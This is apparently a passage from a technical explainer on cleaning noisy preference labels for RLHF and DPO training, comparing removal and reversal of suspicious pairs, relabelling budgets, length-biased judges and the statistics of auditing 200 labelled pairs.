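The "reward gap" method in the comparison follows *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which reported in 2024 that reversing the weakest tenth of its pairs helped. The developer trains several reward models on the dataset itself and treats a pair as wrong if the chosen response's average lead in score is among the smallest. In the majority-vote method, six public reward models score both responses, and a pair is suspicious if more than half of them score the rejected one higher.

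The table shows the average reward of a Llama3-8B policy trained with DPO, as scored by a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
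| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Removal also gave a higher average reward than reversal in 16 of the benchmark's 20 direct comparisons. Reversing by reward gap made the policy worse on three datasets and no better on UltraFeedback, even though Yeh and Li reported the best of the four cut-offs they tried for this method.

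Reversing suspicious labels gains little over removing them unless a large majority are wrong. If 60 per cent of 1,000 suspicious labels are wrong, reversing them all leaves 400 wrong labels. Under the earlier rule for random errors, labels with a 40 per cent error rate carry about 4 per cent as much information as clean ones, so removing the 1,000 pairs instead of reversing them loses only about as much information as 40 clean pairs carry.

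Many suspicious pairs also have faults that reversing the label can't fix. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote would remove and 50 that it would keep. Many of the pairs it would remove had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and the responses were often generic or invented. Yeh and Li also found that some of the labels in this group were correct.

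The improvement from removing data is only partly evidence about wrong labels. Keeping just the 6,000 most complex prompts, without checking any labels, also raised the reward substantially on two datasets. The policies learned to imitate the chosen responses in the cleaned data before DPO training, so better prompts and responses could have helped at both stages. Yeh and Li note that, without true labels, they can't measure how many wrong labels each method caught or how many correct ones it removed.

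Removing the pairs that most of six reward models rejected raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training loss. With four other base models, it raised the reward every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected lowered the score on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 3.27, although the majority vote removed those same pairs and more. Label cleaning alone doesn't explain this result, which may partly reflect variation between runs.

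### Paying for new labels

A developer can have a stronger judge or a person relabel some pairs. If the first judge is calibrated, relabelling the pairs it is least certain about corrects more labels for the same budget. The calibrated judge in the earlier example had about 10 wrong labels among 100 confident pairs and 40 among 100 uncertain ones. If a stronger judge is right on 90 per cent of pairs, relabelling the uncertain group leaves about 20 wrong labels in total, while relabelling 100 pairs chosen at random from the 200 leaves about 35.

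The stronger judge may also mislabel many of the uncertain pairs. If it is right on only 70 per cent of them, 40 wrong labels remain, and dropping the uncertain pairs would be cheaper. Relabelling by uncertainty misses wrong labels that were given with high confidence, so the developer should spend part of the budget on randomly chosen pairs.

People and models can share this work, as they did in curating the preference data for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models. Cho and colleagues used one of these models as their main evaluator. Sharing the work can correct a model's systematic errors only if people check the kinds of pairs it gets wrong. If the human labels are biased, a model that imitates them would spread the bias to more pairs.

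### When the errors favour a feature

The judge from the earlier example who favours longer responses has an overall ε of 0.2. It labels 95 per cent of pairs correctly when the better response is longer and 65 per cent when it is shorter. Its labels fall into two groups of very different reliability:

| Chosen response | Share of pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 65% | 27% |
| Shorter | 35% | 7% |

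Applying the unbiased loss with the correct overall ε makes this bias worse. When the better response is shorter, the loss converts the observed 65 per cent into 75 per cent. When the better response is longer, it converts 95 per cent into 125 per cent, which no predicted probability can reach. The model therefore keeps widening the score gap in those pairs until training stops, increasing its reward for length as well as quality. Label smoothing limits the gap, but the model still rewards length.

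Methods that rely on the policy's own scores can change labels that were right. Once the policy has learned to favour length, the chosen response's lead over the rejected one is smallest in pairs where the chosen response is shorter. PLC-DPO would tend to treat those pairs as reversed, although their labels are the judge's most reliable. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be misleading when the policy and its reference model share systematic errors. DPO-PRO has a different weakness, which is that it barely changes the judge's stated probability when the judge is confident that the longer response is better.

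A vote of reward models helps if their errors differ. If all six favour length, they will agree with wrong labels that rank the longer response higher and reject some correct labels that rank the shorter one higher. Yeh and Li's evaluation might not reveal this, because a separate reward model can share the preference. Their other measure used GPT-4o as a judge, which may also favour length.

### Two explanations for the same labels

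No method can tell from the labels alone whether a judge is biased or reflects people's preferences. Suppose a judge's labels favour the longer response in 65 per cent of pairs with equally useful content. The labels are accurate if people would also choose the longer response 65 per cent of the time, but biased if people are indifferent to length.

The two explanations can also fit every other pair equally well. Let p be the probability that people prefer the longer response. In the example above, the biased judge errs 5 per cent of the time when people prefer the longer response and 35 per cent of the time when they prefer the shorter one, so it favours the longer response with probability 0.95p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.35 + 0.6p. An error-free judge would produce the same labels with the same frequencies if it reported the preferences of a different population, whose members prefer the longer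 response with probability 0.35 + 0.6p.

A training method that sees only the prompts, responses and labels can't tell whether a reward for length is correct or a mistake when the data has the same distribution in both cases. Collecting more pairs won't help, because they will follow that same distribution. Random errors create the same ambiguity. A response that is chosen in 74 per cent of labels could truly win 74 per cent of the time, or it could win 90 per cent of the time with a fifth of the labels reversed.

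The methods above distinguish such cases by assuming, for example, that the error rate is known, that the policy is usually right, or that similar responses deserve similar ratings. To test an assumption about length, a developer can ask people to compare responses that differ only in padding or, for problems with one right answer, use a reliable answer key. A second judge's labels are useful evidence only if the developer has reason to think that the second judge doesn't share the first one's bias.

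### What an audit of 200 pairs can show

In an audit, people check a random sample of labels. If they find 20 errors in 200 pairs, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about

±1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/200) = ±4.2 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 6 and 14 per cent. Narrowing the range to two percentage points either way takes about 860 pairs, and narrowing it to one point either way takes about 3,500.

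The smaller audit is precise enough for many decisions. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in the unbiased loss rises from 1.14 at an error rate of 6 per cent to 1.39 at 14 per cent, so the uncertainty has a moderate effect. The audit can also show whether a program such as Cleanlab flags far too many or far too few labels.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 5 per cent of pairs, independently of the judge, a true error rate of 10 per cent looks like 14 per cent. Having two people check each pair and discuss their disagreements reduces these mistakes, but it can't settle pairs where people's tastes differ.

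The developer can learn more from the same 200 checks by splitting them by a suspected bias. Suppose they check 100 labels in which the chosen response is longer and 100 in which it is shorter. For the judge that favours length, they would expect about 27 errors in the first group and 7 in the second. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the audit would probably detect the bias. A judge with the same overall error rate but random errors would make about 20 errors in each group.

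Weighting the two groups by their shares of the dataset also gives estimates of the judge's error rates, which are 5 per cent when the better response is longer and 35 per cent when it is shorter. Using these rates in place of a single ε, a developer can correct the judge's 65 per cent preference for longer responses to (0.65 − 0.35)/0.6, or 50 per cent. The correction is rough because it rests on only 200 checks, and it covers only the feature that the developer tested.
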